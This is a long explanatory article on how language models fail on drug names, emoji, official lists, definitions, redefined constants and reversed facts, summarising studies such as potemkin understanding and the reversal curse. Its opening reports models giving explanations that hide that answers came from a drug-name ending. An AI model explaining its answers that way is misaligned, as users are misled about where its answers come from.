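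The models' explanations seldom mentioned that the answers relied on the ending. Mo and colleagues prompted each model to explain its choices for 70 real drugs from the "ending" category. OLMo chose the right definition for 56 of them, and three of those explanations mentioned the ending. For Qwen it was three of 51, and for Meditron one of 65. A user who reads an explanation that omits the ending could easily assume the answer came from specific knowledge of the drug.

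This reliance seems stronger for rare drugs. In the multiple-choice task, OLMo's affix scores tended to be higher, and its whole-name scores lower, for drugs that appeared less often in its training text, though both correlations with frequency were weak (−0.21 and 0.17). Versions saved during training show that OLMo also began responding to endings before it began responding to whole names. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that patterns are easier to learn than arbitrary facts, since the same ending recurs across many drugs.

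### Drugs that share an ending

The shortcut can do harm even when it leads to a real drug. Antazoline is an antihistamine, but when asked whether it helps with allergic conjunctivitis, an eye allergy, OLMo gave it the mechanism of naphazoline, a decongestant. OLMo described antazoline as a drug that narrows blood vessels and does nothing about the underlying allergy.

Antazoline's affix score in the open task was 2.27. A score above 1 means that OLMo gave "Yes" a higher probability for made-up drug names, built from nonsense stems and the ending -azoline, than for the real name.

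When asked about seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug, OLMo also gave targets and trial results that belong to other -ciclib drugs. The shared ending doesn't explain every error in that answer. OLMo gave "ABT-199" as another name for seliciclib, but that is a code name for venetoclax, a leukaemia drug with a different ending. By contrast, Mo and colleagues judged OLMo's descriptions of minocycline and zolpidem correct, and both drugs had high whole-name scores. These four examples illustrate the difference, but they are too few to show how often such mix-ups happen.

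To find where the ending takes effect, Mo and colleagues ran OLMo on a nonsense name and replaced some of the numbers inside the network with numbers from a run on a name with a real ending. If the answer moved towards the class that fits the ending, those numbers carried information about it. OLMo processes text in 32 successive layers. Replacing numbers at the last token of the drug name had strong effects in roughly layers 2 to 10. In later layers, the effect moved to the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. Inserting numbers from a name with a real stem had much less effect. Qwen showed the same pattern.

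The early layers therefore seem to combine the ending with the rest of the name, and later layers use the result to choose an answer. Mo and colleagues also changed OLMo's answers by shifting the numbers in layer 8 along a single direction. A shift one way made it switch to "non-existent drug" in 84% of the cases where it had strongly preferred the definition, and a shift the other way made it accept 76% of the invented drugs that it had firmly rejected. This is good evidence that the information from the ending causes the answers, at least in a small model.

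### Guessing a person's language from their name

Much older models also guessed from names. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) studied BERT, an early Google model that fills in a missing word. BERT correctly completed "The native language of Jean Marais is ..." with "French". But for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, it gave "Italian". It also gave "Spanish" for Sylvia Lopez and "English" for Annick Alane, both French-speaking actors.

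A surname is much weaker evidence of a person's native language than a drug name's ending is of the drug's class, because WHO chooses the ending to match the class and nobody chooses surnames that way. Families do pass on both surnames and languages, so the two often go together, and BERT's guesses were right often enough to raise its score on LAMA, then a standard test of factual knowledge.

Poerner and colleagues therefore removed questions with helpful names from the test. Their first filter deleted every question whose answer appeared in the name, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla. This removed 12% of the questions overall and 81% of those about manufacturers. For questions about people, the second filter had BERT complete sentences such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ...", and it deleted the question about Jean Marais if French was among the top three answers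 for either of his names.

The smaller version of BERT correctly answered 29.2% of the original questions, 22.3% of those left after the first filter and 20.2% of those left after both. The drop may overstate how much BERT guessed, because the filters also delete questions that it could have answered from real knowledge. For example, its training text may well have included the fact that Jean Marais was French. But Poerner and colleagues also tested a version that received a code for each person or thing in place of the name, and its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%. If the deleted questions had simply been easier, its score should have fallen more.

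### The seahorse emoji

Unlike drug names, emoji have no endings that a model could misread. The Unicode Consortium maintains the international standard for text characters and decides which emoji to include. It has included a tropical fish, an octopus, a jellyfish and a coral, but never a seahorse. According to Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026), Unicode declined a proposal for one in 2018. The emoji sets of the Japanese phone companies SoftBank and NTT DoCoMo from the late 1990s did not include one either.

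In 2025 several chatbots still asserted that the emoji existed, and some repeatedly changed their answer while trying to produce it. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* gives an example from GPT-5: "Wait, no, yes, here you go, no, not at all." An explanation has to cover both why models accepted that the emoji existed and why they got stuck when they tried to output it.

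The AI researcher Theia Vogel addressed both in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025). Vogel offers two possible explanations for the first, which *llms and the seahorse emoji* (2025) quotes. Models may have learned from the many people who wrongly believe that a seahorse emoji exists. Or people and models may have arrived at this belief separately, because Unicode has so many other sea animals that a seahorse seems likely.

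Many people make the same mistake and clearly remember an emoji of a small seahorse with a curled tail, usually facing left. Emojipedia calls this a Mandela effect, a shared false memory. The term comes from people who wrongly remember Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s.

Sephton (2026), in *Long time no sea*, found a seahorse in an older set of pictures, shown in the manual of a 1988 Toshiba word processor. It took the dragon's place in the zodiac, and the Japanese word for seahorse means "the dragon's lost child". Few people probably used that machine, so it is unlikely to be the source of the memory of a seahorse emoji.

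Vogel's two explanations are hard to choose between, and both may be true. One could test them by asking models about other sea animals that have no emoji and that few people claim to remember having one. If models also said those emoji existed, copying a popular mistake could not be the whole explanation.

To explain why models got stuck, Vogel used the logit lens, which converts the numbers in an intermediate layer into tokens as if that layer were the last one. This lets researchers see which output the network is preparing. The blog post *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an explanation, which it credits to Brian Huang, of how a network produces a word. To output "hello", the network has to build up a set of numbers close to the one that represents the token "hello". The final step compares these numbers with every available token and favours the closest matches.

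When a model is about to output a seahorse emoji, it builds up an internal representation of something like "seahorse" plus "emoji". The same method works for a real emoji because a matching token exists. No token matches a seahorse emoji, so the final step can only pick something nearby, such as a fish.

The model can detect the fish only once it is part of the text, which would explain the "Wait, no" that follows. ChatGPT and Claude corrected themselves in a similar way after first answering that 2027 was not next year, but that question had a correct answer. There is no seahorse emoji, so a model that still treats it as real can only try again and produce another wrong emoji.

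More recent models do better on this question. *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, a comparison by the AI company Opper, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Sonar Pro to choose between "Yes", "No" and "Maybe". All five answered "No". This was easier than being asked to produce the emoji, because a model could answer correctly without trying to output one.

The models may also have learned about this one emoji rather than become better at judging what Unicode includes. Sonar Pro's answer cited Emojipedia and online discussions of the false memory. heise online found that Gemini and Meta AI, which correctly said there was no such emoji, could refer to a blog post about the phenomenon. Posts mocking the 2027 error may have helped to spread it, whereas publicity about the seahorse emoji seems to have helped models answer correctly. That publicity would not help with a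 missing emoji that nobody has written about.

### Searching and comparing whole lists

Some questions require a model to go through a whole list. *AI Overview jokes* (Language Log, February 2025) describes how Google's AI Overview answered the search "elements that end in um but not ium". The correct answers are molybdenum, tantalum, platinum and lanthanum, plus aluminum in American spelling. The overview once gave aluminum as the only such element, and later it seemed to find none. A reader reported getting sulfur as an answer.

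Sulfur is a real element, so the overview's mistake was about spelling rather than an invented name. Another reader asked Google for the last two letters of "aluminum" and got "l" and "u", after an irrelevant remark about the chemical symbol Al. These errors are more like the miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK than the seahorse emoji.

The blogger Terence Eden has repeatedly tried the question of which top-level domains share a name with a valid HTML5 element. A top-level domain is the last part of a web address, such as .com or .de, and an HTML element is a component of a web page, such as "video" or "menu". An official register fixes the list of domains, and the HTML standard fixes the list of elements. In *False Friends*, Eden (2023) compared the two lists and found fifteen matches: audio, br, data, hr, li, link, map, menu, search, select, style, td, th, tr and video. Two more domains, center and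 tt, match elements that are now obsolete.

In 2023, ChatGPT named .dev and .app as top-level domains that match HTML elements. Both are real domains, but HTML has no element called "dev" or "app". Two years later, Eden tested three chatbots in *LLMs are still surprisingly bad at some simple tasks*. ChatGPT gave six matches, but two of them, .code and .nav, are not domains. Gemini mostly listed HTML elements, whether or not the domains existed. Claude's seven matches were all correct, but it missed the other eight.

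*Are LLMs still surprisingly bad at some simple tasks?* (Eden, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Gemini's default Flash model invented elements called "app", "art" and "bar" and a domain called .a, although a top-level domain needs at least two characters. With extended thinking, Gemini didn't invent anything, but it missed four matches. Claude missed "search" and "select" and left out all country domains, such as .br for Brazil. Perplexity returned 54 matches, most of them wrong. GPT-6 Astra, on a high reasoning setting, seemed to find every match and noted that two of the elements were obsolete. Siri also gave a correct answer, copied from Eden's own website.

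These are single attempts by one blogger and some friends, so they can't give reliable error rates for any model. But the invented items are informative because most of them look plausible. .codes is a real domain, and "nav" is a real HTML element. "Dimicillin" resembles the names of real penicillins, and a seahorse would fit among the sea animals that Unicode has adopted. In each case the model extends a regular pattern to something that the relevant authority never included.

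Such errors are hard to avoid because the gaps in an official list often follow no rule. For example, .codes is an internet domain but .code is not, and the meanings of the two words don't explain why. It is also harder to learn what is missing from a list than what is on it, because people write about the emoji they use and the websites they visit, but hardly anyone writes that .code is not a domain. A model has to infer this from the absence of .code in addresses, which is difficult because many real domains seldom appear there either.

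Having the lists in the text should therefore help. In 2025, one of Eden's readers had a model write out both lists before combining them. The result contained no invented items but included only ten of the fifteen matches. The model may have left items out when it wrote the lists or when it compared them. A short program that compares the two official lists avoids both problems.

Even then, the answer depends on what counts as a valid element. HTML lets developers create custom elements, whose names must start with a lower-case letter and contain a hyphen but no capitals. Computers store non-Latin domains in a coded form, such as xn--11b4c3d for a Hindi one, and Eden points out that more than 150 of these meet the rule. Most people who ask probably mean only the built-in elements. If custom elements count, fifteen matches is far too few, and a model would be right to extend the pattern,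 because the standard accepts any name that fits it.

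## Definitions: stating them, applying them and accepting a changed one

A definition settles even cases that nobody has written about, while an official list settles only the names on it. Anyone who knows what a haiku is can tell whether a poem written this morning is one. A model can recite the definition because many books and web pages repeat it, so a correct recitation is weak evidence that the model can use the definition. In harder tests, a model must apply a definition, notice that one is damaged or missing, or work with a new one.

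### Stating a definition and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) compares how well seven models could define concepts with how well they could apply them. The 32 concepts came from literature (such as the haiku), game theory (such as the zero-sum game) and the psychology of bias (such as the sunk cost fallacy). The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time.

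In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to write text in that scheme, it chose words that did not rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that they did not. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a failure a "potemkin", after the villages with impressive fronts and nothing behind them.

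Their argument starts from exams for people. A person who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will state the wrong pattern and also write faulty haiku. Because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, a few well-chosen questions can rule out all of the likely misunderstandings. Mancoridis and colleagues call the smallest set of questions that does this a keystone set, S. They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each possible example or definition x as valid (1) or invalid (0), and they write f* for the correct interpretation. For any f that a person might hold:

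if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it correctly answers every question in a set that would be enough to show that a person understands the concept, but gets at least one other question about it wrong. Exams written for people are then a poor guide to what the model can do.

In the main experiment, the keystone was simply the definition. The models also had to classify examples, write new examples under extra conditions, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. The potemkin rate is the share of these answers that were wrong, counting only concepts that the model had defined correctly. In the classification task, guessing is right half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues double the share to make 1 equal to guessing:

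potemkin rate for writing or editing = wrong answers ÷ all answers

potemkin rate for classifying = 2 × (wrong answers ÷ all answers)

| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
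| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| All seven | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The doubling makes the classification column easy to misread. A rate of 0.55 means that the models misclassified 27.5% of the examples, not 55%.

The models still made many errors on concepts they could define, but some may have other causes. The writing tasks added conditions that had little to do with the concept. One asked for a three-by-three game with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Many students who can define Pareto optimality would need several attempts. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every writing task in game theory, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of those on psychological biases. Poetry is difficult for a different reason, because rhyme and metre depend on sound, which a model has to infer from written tokens.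 A failed rhyme may therefore be more like miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK than misunderstanding "ABAB".

The comparison with people is also incomplete, because Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people. They show selected mistakes that a person who understood the concept would be unlikely to make. They do answer the objection that reciting a definition is too easy a test of understanding, because the models did only modestly better on further questions when several correct classifications were also required.

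A separate test of consistency had nine models write examples and non-examples of each concept, then judge their own work in a new conversation. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 equals guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which both write out long reasoning, scored 0.04 and 0.03. The reasoning can't be the whole explanation for their low scores, because Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.09 without it.

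DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted itself, so its classification errors need another explanation. It misclassified 9% of the examples in game theory, where the definition settles the answer, but 41% of those on psychological biases. For the psychological biases, three psychologists labelled Reddit posts, and their majority vote became the answer key. Deciding whether a post shows "naive cynicism" takes judgement as well as a definition, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements.

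Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write questions related to ones they had answered correctly, then answer the new questions and grade those answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and answered that they were third cousins. This is right, because the brothers' parents are great-great-grandparents of both people. But Claude then graded the answer as wrong.

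Across nine models, the potemkin rate in this test was 0.62, so 31% of the grades differed from the expected one. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because a model might also accept its own wrong answers. But models also had to insert a subtle error into an answer and then reject that answer. If a model failed to insert a real error, a correct grade counted as a mistake.

These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, so their rates can't be applied to current models. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had low inconsistency, which suggests that self-contradictions, at least, were already becoming rarer.

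### Spotting a damaged definition

A model that knows a definition should also notice when part of it is wrong. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) tested this with newer models in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*. They took definitions from an international standard for software vocabulary and used a program to introduce errors into 4,618 of them.

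In 2,678 cases the program deleted one phrase and left a grammatical sentence. The definition of "hyperparameter", for example, lost the words "of a neural network". In the other 1,940 cases the program replaced important words with related ones. It mostly chose words similar enough to sound plausible but not so similar that they were synonyms. In the definition of "ontology", "terms" became "relation" and "knowledge" became "aspects".

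Each model judged the real and damaged versions separately, answering "True" or "False" with an explanation. Ejaz and colleagues expected the models to recognise the real definitions and miss much of the damage, but most did the opposite. The last column below is the average of the other two, so a model that always answered "False" would score 50% there.

| Model | Real definitions accepted (%) | Damaged definitions rejected (%) | Average (%) |
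|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 74.6 | 63.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8 | 94.4 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2 | 96.1 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9 | 89.6 | 61.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2 | 92.1 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3 | 96.2 | 56.3 |

Models that scored high at catching damaged definitions did so mostly because they tended to reject every definition. GPT-5.2 without reasoning caught the most damaged definitions, but it also rejected five out of six real ones.

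The prompt may explain much of this. The version Ejaz and colleagues print includes the question "Is this technical definition correct?" and has a space for the definition but not for the term. If the models were never given the term, they had to guess what each definition was for, and rejecting a vague one would be reasonable. In a sample of real definitions that GPT-5.2 with reasoning had rejected, 62% of its criticisms were accurate but too strict. For most of the other models, though, the criticisms were largely wrong or invented.

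Deletions were harder to catch than replaced words. Opus 4.6 caught 83% of the definitions with replaced words but only 48% of those with a missing phrase. All six set-ups accepted the same 69 damaged definitions, and 62 of these had a phrase missing. If the six had made their mistakes independently, they would almost certainly never have all accepted the same damaged definition, so something about these definitions misled all of them.

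The definition of "conversational", one of the 69, describes a system in which the interaction "between the user and the system" resembles a human dialogue. The damaged version left out the quoted words, so it could also describe two machines talking to each other. It is still true of conversational systems, though, and many people would accept it. A model that accepts it may be interpreting "correct" as "true" rather than "complete", which has more to do with its defaults than with missing knowledge.

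Other explanations show that the model could supply the missing phrase. In standby redundancy, spare parts stay idle "until a failure occurs in a primary element". The damaged definition stopped at "occurs". GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted it, yet explained that the spare takes over when the primary element fails. Demand paging moves data into a computer's main storage only when a program needs it. The damaged definition left out where the data goes. Opus 4.6 judged it correct, although its own explanation included "into main memory".

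These models had the missing piece, either from stored knowledge or by inferring it from the rest of the sentence, but they did not compare it with the text they were given. People make the same mistake when they proofread a familiar passage and see the word that should be there.

Ejaz and colleagues found 78 damaged definitions that both reasoning models accepted and at least one model without reasoning rejected. They suggest that broad knowledge can hide a gap. The two explanations above support this, but the 78 cases are weaker evidence because the models without reasoning rejected most definitions anyway.

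### Definitions that a document keeps elsewhere

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, removed the definition. Contracts often give an ordinary word a special meaning and state it only once. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit at the end, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that is not on the list, GPT-5.6-terra answered wrongly when given only the reporting clause and correctly when also given the definition.

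The model answered wrongly because it never had the definition and used the everyday meaning of the word, so the error is not a failure to apply a definition. This can easily happen in practice. When Wu and Xiao used search software to pick out passages for questions about contracts, the passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

For a more controlled test, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Some terms were common words with their usual meaning, some were common words with a new meaning, and some were made-up words. The table shows how often two models chose a wrong answer from four options without seeing the definitions.

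| Type of term | GPT-6-astra, wrong (%) | DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Common word, new meaning | 36.5 | 44.2 |
| Made-up word | 12.7 | 25.3 |
| Common word, usual meaning | 4.2 | 14.8 |

Both models did much better on made-up words than on familiar words given a new meaning. Unfamiliarity alone therefore can't explain the errors. A made-up word has no usual meaning to mislead the model, so the model has to rely on the surrounding text.

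The models also gave little warning when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 229 of 761 questions on its first attempt, and on 93 of these it repeated its wrong answer in all ten further attempts. Taking the majority of the ten answers still left 142 questions wrong. On the redefined words, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones. Asking the model again, or asking how sure it is, would therefore catch few of these errors.

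Supplying the original definition raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 70% to 97%. Supplying DeepSeek's own explanation of the term, written without the source, raised it only to 71%, because the explanation corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. Many of the correct options shared words with the definitions, which made them easier to spot. But on 180 questions that passed a check for such overlap, the original definition raised accuracy from 62% to 91%.

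The results for real documents are less reliable. In contracts, definitions raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy only from 79% to 84%, and about half of the original errors remained. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, which the model did not see. Some questions were also faulty. Models drafted the answer keys, and when two other models checked 20 questions of each kind, both supported the key for 18 of the invented-vocabulary questions, 13 of the contract questions and 3 of the questions about Reddit communities. The questions also didn't allow the reply that the answer depends on how the contract defines the word, so they can't show whether a model would ask for the definition if it could.

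### Impossible or merely false

The definition of "bachelor" rules out a married bachelor, but it doesn't rule out a bachelor who lives on the Moon, even though none does. If a model uses definitions, its internal processing might distinguish statements that can't be true from statements that are false but could have been true.

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, looked for something close to this in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The study used 17 philosophical cases, such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. Each case had three rewordings and a coherent control, such as a square drawn inside a circle, for a total of 85 statements. Lee then trained a simple formula to distinguish the coherent statements from the others, using the numbers inside the network just before it answered.

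On cases that were not in its training data, the formula's best average accuracy on the two groups was 79%. Guessing would give 50%, and formulas that used only the length or wording of a statement reached at most 54%. The model's own answers distinguished the two groups much less well. It labelled 58 of the 85 statements as paradoxes and recognised only 7 of the 17 coherent ones.

This suggests that the network carries some information about coherence that its answers don't fully reflect. But Lee did not include a group of coherent but false statements, so the experiment can't show whether the network separates the impossible from the false. The formula may have detected something broader, such as how strange a statement is. Every coherent statement was also a control, so another difference in how Lee wrote the controls could have helped the formula separate the groups. A direct test would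 compare statements such as "This triangle has four sides" with similarly worded statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome".

### Giving π a new value

A definition can also change for the length of a conversation. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. One winning entry, Redefine, had 1,244 questions. A typical prompt redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit, with 4 and 3 as the options. People agreed with the intended answers on every question in a sample.

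In every family of models tested, the largest model did worse than the smallest. The smallest models all scored above chance, but in more than half of the families the largest scored at or below chance. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt.

*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test in the programming language Python. Python's len function measures length, and its print function displays things. A single line of code can swap the two names. After that, a programmer has to write len(print(x)) instead of print(len(x)) to display the length of x.

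Miceli-Barone and colleagues put such a swap in front of 1,000 functions from public code. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to the correctly adjusted code and to the original code, which the swap had made wrong. Every model preferred the wrong version every time. Chat models were asked to choose between the two versions and did little better. OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, were right less than 4% of the time, and Anthropic's 10% to 18%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the usual wording was misleading them.

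These early results are now mainly of historical interest. Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, looked more closely at when models fall back on the old value. They gave 19 models new values for 15 constants and 16 units. Some prompts changed π to 4.5, 500 or −10, and others gave it the value of another constant, such as Planck's constant, a tiny number from quantum physics. Among the units, a minute might have 100 seconds.

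The questions had three levels of difficulty. For π, the easiest question was to give its first digit, the next was to multiply π by 3, and the hardest was to give the Earth's surface area, which a model has to connect with π by itself. The table shows how many of the 15 answers to the hardest questions matched the standard value when each constant was given the value of a very different one.

| Model | Before the change, free answer | After the change, free answer | After the change, multiple choice |
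|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 12 | 5 | 11 |
| Llama 3 405B | 11 | 8 | 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10 | 7 | 11 |
| Mistral Large (123B) | 8 | 11 | 10 |

After the change, larger models mostly still gave the standard value more often than smaller ones, especially when it was among the options. This is partly because a small model can't revert to a value it hasn't learned. That doesn't fully explain the Llama results, where the largest model went from 11 standard answers before the change to 8 after it, and the smallest went from 8 to 3. In the Mistral family, even the smallest model gave almost as many standard answers after the change as before.

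Refusals also affect the comparison. With free answers and no examples in the prompt, refusals made up more than half of Llama 8B's other wrong answers, but about 1% of Llama 405B's. Each cell has 15 questions, so two or three answers can change the result.

Size had a much weaker effect on easy questions. When Llama 405B had to give the first digit of a constant with an unrealistic new value, such as −10 for π, it never used the standard value in its free-form answers. Extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced the problem only slightly. Showing the models worked examples helped more often than asking for step-by-step reasoning, but it did not remove the problem.

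More recent models handle simple redefinitions much better. Wu and Xiao ran all 1,244 Redefine questions on 2026 models. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%. Without the redefinition, both GPT models chose the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so they were responding to the new definition.

The decline in scores with model size that McKenzie and colleagues saw in 2023 was therefore not permanent. The Redefine questions have been public since then, so some may have been in the newer models' training data. They are also more like Stringli and colleagues' easy questions than the one about the Earth's surface area, so the high scores don't show how these models handle a changed value that the question never mentions.

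### Recalled values and sensible defaults

When a prompt changes a definition and a model still answers by the usual one, it has most likely recalled the usual value or wording and used it in place of the one in the prompt. A model that answers 3 to the question about π as 462 is unlikely to be missing a rule, because the prompt supplies the new value and the model can give the first digit of the usual one. A model that could not do the task would make varied mistakes, or be right about half the time when choosing between two options. Scores far below 50%, as in the Python test, mean that the models reliably choose the answer that would normally be right.

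On harder questions, a model may not use the constant's value at all. Many web pages give the Earth's surface area as about 510 million square kilometres, so a model can recall that figure without calculating it from π. Larger models have probably stored more such results, which would help explain why they gave standard answers more often despite the changed values. Across the models that Stringli and colleagues tested, those that answered more of the hardest questions correctly with the ordinary values also tended to give more of the ordinary answers after constants had swapped values (a correlation of about 0.67 for free answers).

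One reply is that keeping to the standard meaning is usually sensible, because a user who writes that a minute has 100 seconds may have made a typing error or may be trying to mislead the model. Stringli and colleagues acknowledge that refusing a redefinition makes a model harder to manipulate but less flexible in its reasoning.

The reply is especially strong for some of their own questions. If π takes the value of Planck's constant, the usual formula gives the Earth roughly the surface area of a single atom. But changing the value of the symbol π does not change the Earth's size, only whether the formula for the area of a sphere can still use that symbol. A model that answers 510 million square kilometres is arguably right about the Earth, even though the test counts its answer as an error.

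Units are different, because people could decide that a minute has 100 seconds. Some units already have more than one accepted value, such as the gallon, which is larger in Britain than in the United States. Stringli and colleagues found that models fell back on standard values less often for units than for constants. They suggest this is because calculations seldom use the values of units. Another reason may be that a new length for the minute is easier to make sense of than a new value for π.

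In the Python test, once a program swaps len and print, the computer follows the new meanings, and code that uses the old ones does the wrong thing. A contract's definition of "Trademarks" is binding in a similar way. In both cases the text itself defines the word, so a model that keeps to the usual meaning isn't being cautious.

When asked an ordinary question, a model can give both answers, saying that the first digit is 4 under the new definition and that the usual value of π starts with 3. The Redefine task allowed only one of the two, so it could not give credit for a reply like this.

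## Reversed relations: knowing the son's mother but not the mother's son

One fact can also follow from another because of what a word means. The name of Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, is an arbitrary fact, but anyone who knows it and understands "mother" and "son" can say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, reported that GPT-4 correctly named Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Researchers still call this kind of failure the reversal curse.

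### Which relations can be turned round

A fact of this kind links two things, A and B, by a relation R. Its reverse links B to A by the inverse relation, R⁻¹:

A R B → B R⁻¹ A

If A is heavier than B, then B is lighter than A. If A is a parent of B, then B is a child of A. Some relations, such as "is a friend of" and "is married to", are their own inverse.

A reversed fact must use the correct inverse relation. If Bob is Alice's father, Alice is Bob's child, but "father" alone does not tell us whether the child is a son or a daughter. The reverse question can also have more answers than the original, since a person has only one biological mother, who can have several sons.

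Swapping the two sides of "A is B" is valid only when "is" means that A and B are the same thing. "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" can be reversed, but "a penguin is a bird" does not mean that a bird is a penguin, because penguins are only one kind of bird. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, warn that a test that always swaps the two sides may reward models for reversing facts that can't be reversed.

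### Invented celebrities and real ones

Berglund and colleagues first used facts about invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For 30 people, the name always came before the description, and for another 30 the description came first. Facts about 30 more people appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts work both ways. Each fact appeared in many wordings. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 by continuing its training on these sentences, then tested it with new questions. The table gives the percentage of exactly right answers from the largest version, which has 175 billion weights.

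| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50% is lower partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name. The scores in the last column are lower than picking one of the 30 names at random would give. In all four sizes of GPT-3 that Berglund and colleagues tested, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Llama-1, a model from Meta, also failed, and training a small GPT-3 on a larger set of 40,000 sentences did not help.

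The question about Tom Cruise comes from a second experiment, which used real people and no extra training. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named 79% of them. This produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave GPT-4 the parent's name and asked for a child, it succeeded for 33% of the pairs.

These two percentages are less comparable than they look. The second test included only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the first direction, which widens the gap, but one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success, which narrows it. GPT-4 may also have avoided some questions because its training discouraged it from revealing personal information, but Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child. The likely reason is that people write about Tom Cruise's mother far more often than about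 Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, although nobody outside OpenAI can check this in GPT-4's training text.

### Why learning B after A leaves no way back

The way a network trains on a sentence helps explain this failure. Take "Daphne Barrington is the director of A Journey Through Time". When the network predicts the film's title, the director's name is already in its input, so training strengthens the link from the name to the title. When it predicts the name, at the start of the sentence, its input contains nothing about the film, so the sentence doesn't train it to get from the film to the name.

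Jeon and colleagues work this out for a very simple network with a single layer. It stores a number s(A→B) for how strongly reading A supports B as the next token. The probability of B after A is then:

p(B after A) = e^s(A→B) ÷ (sum of e^s(A→C) over every token C)

Training on "A B" raises s(A→B) and lowers s(A→C) for every other token C. But the reverse question depends on s(B→A), a separate number that this training never changes. Jeon and colleagues prove that if all the numbers start at zero, p(B after A) approaches 1 while p(A after B) stays at 1 divided by the number of tokens, or 0.002% with 50,000 tokens.

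Real networks have many layers and use the same weights for many facts, so learning a fact in one direction could in principle help with the other. Berglund and colleagues suggest why it doesn't. Training may change the network's representation of Daphne Barrington to include information about the film. Changing the film's representation as well would make sense, but each adjustment improves only the prediction the network is making at that moment.

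### The same fact in the prompt

Language models can easily reverse a fact when the prompt contains it. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 prompts that each contained a sentence about an invented celebrity, followed by the reverse question, and it answered almost all of them correctly. Even the smallest version, with 350 million weights, scored at least 96%.

That test was very easy, because the model only had to copy a name from the sentence it had just read. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues made it harder in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They put all the sentences into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the model had to find the right person among many, and they compared the right name with three wrong ones. The model scored close to 100%. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, without them in the prompt, it scored close to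 zero, although guessing would give 25%. Whatever the question was, it preferred names that had followed a description in training. This is shallow pattern-matching, because the model had learned which names tend to come at the end of a sentence.

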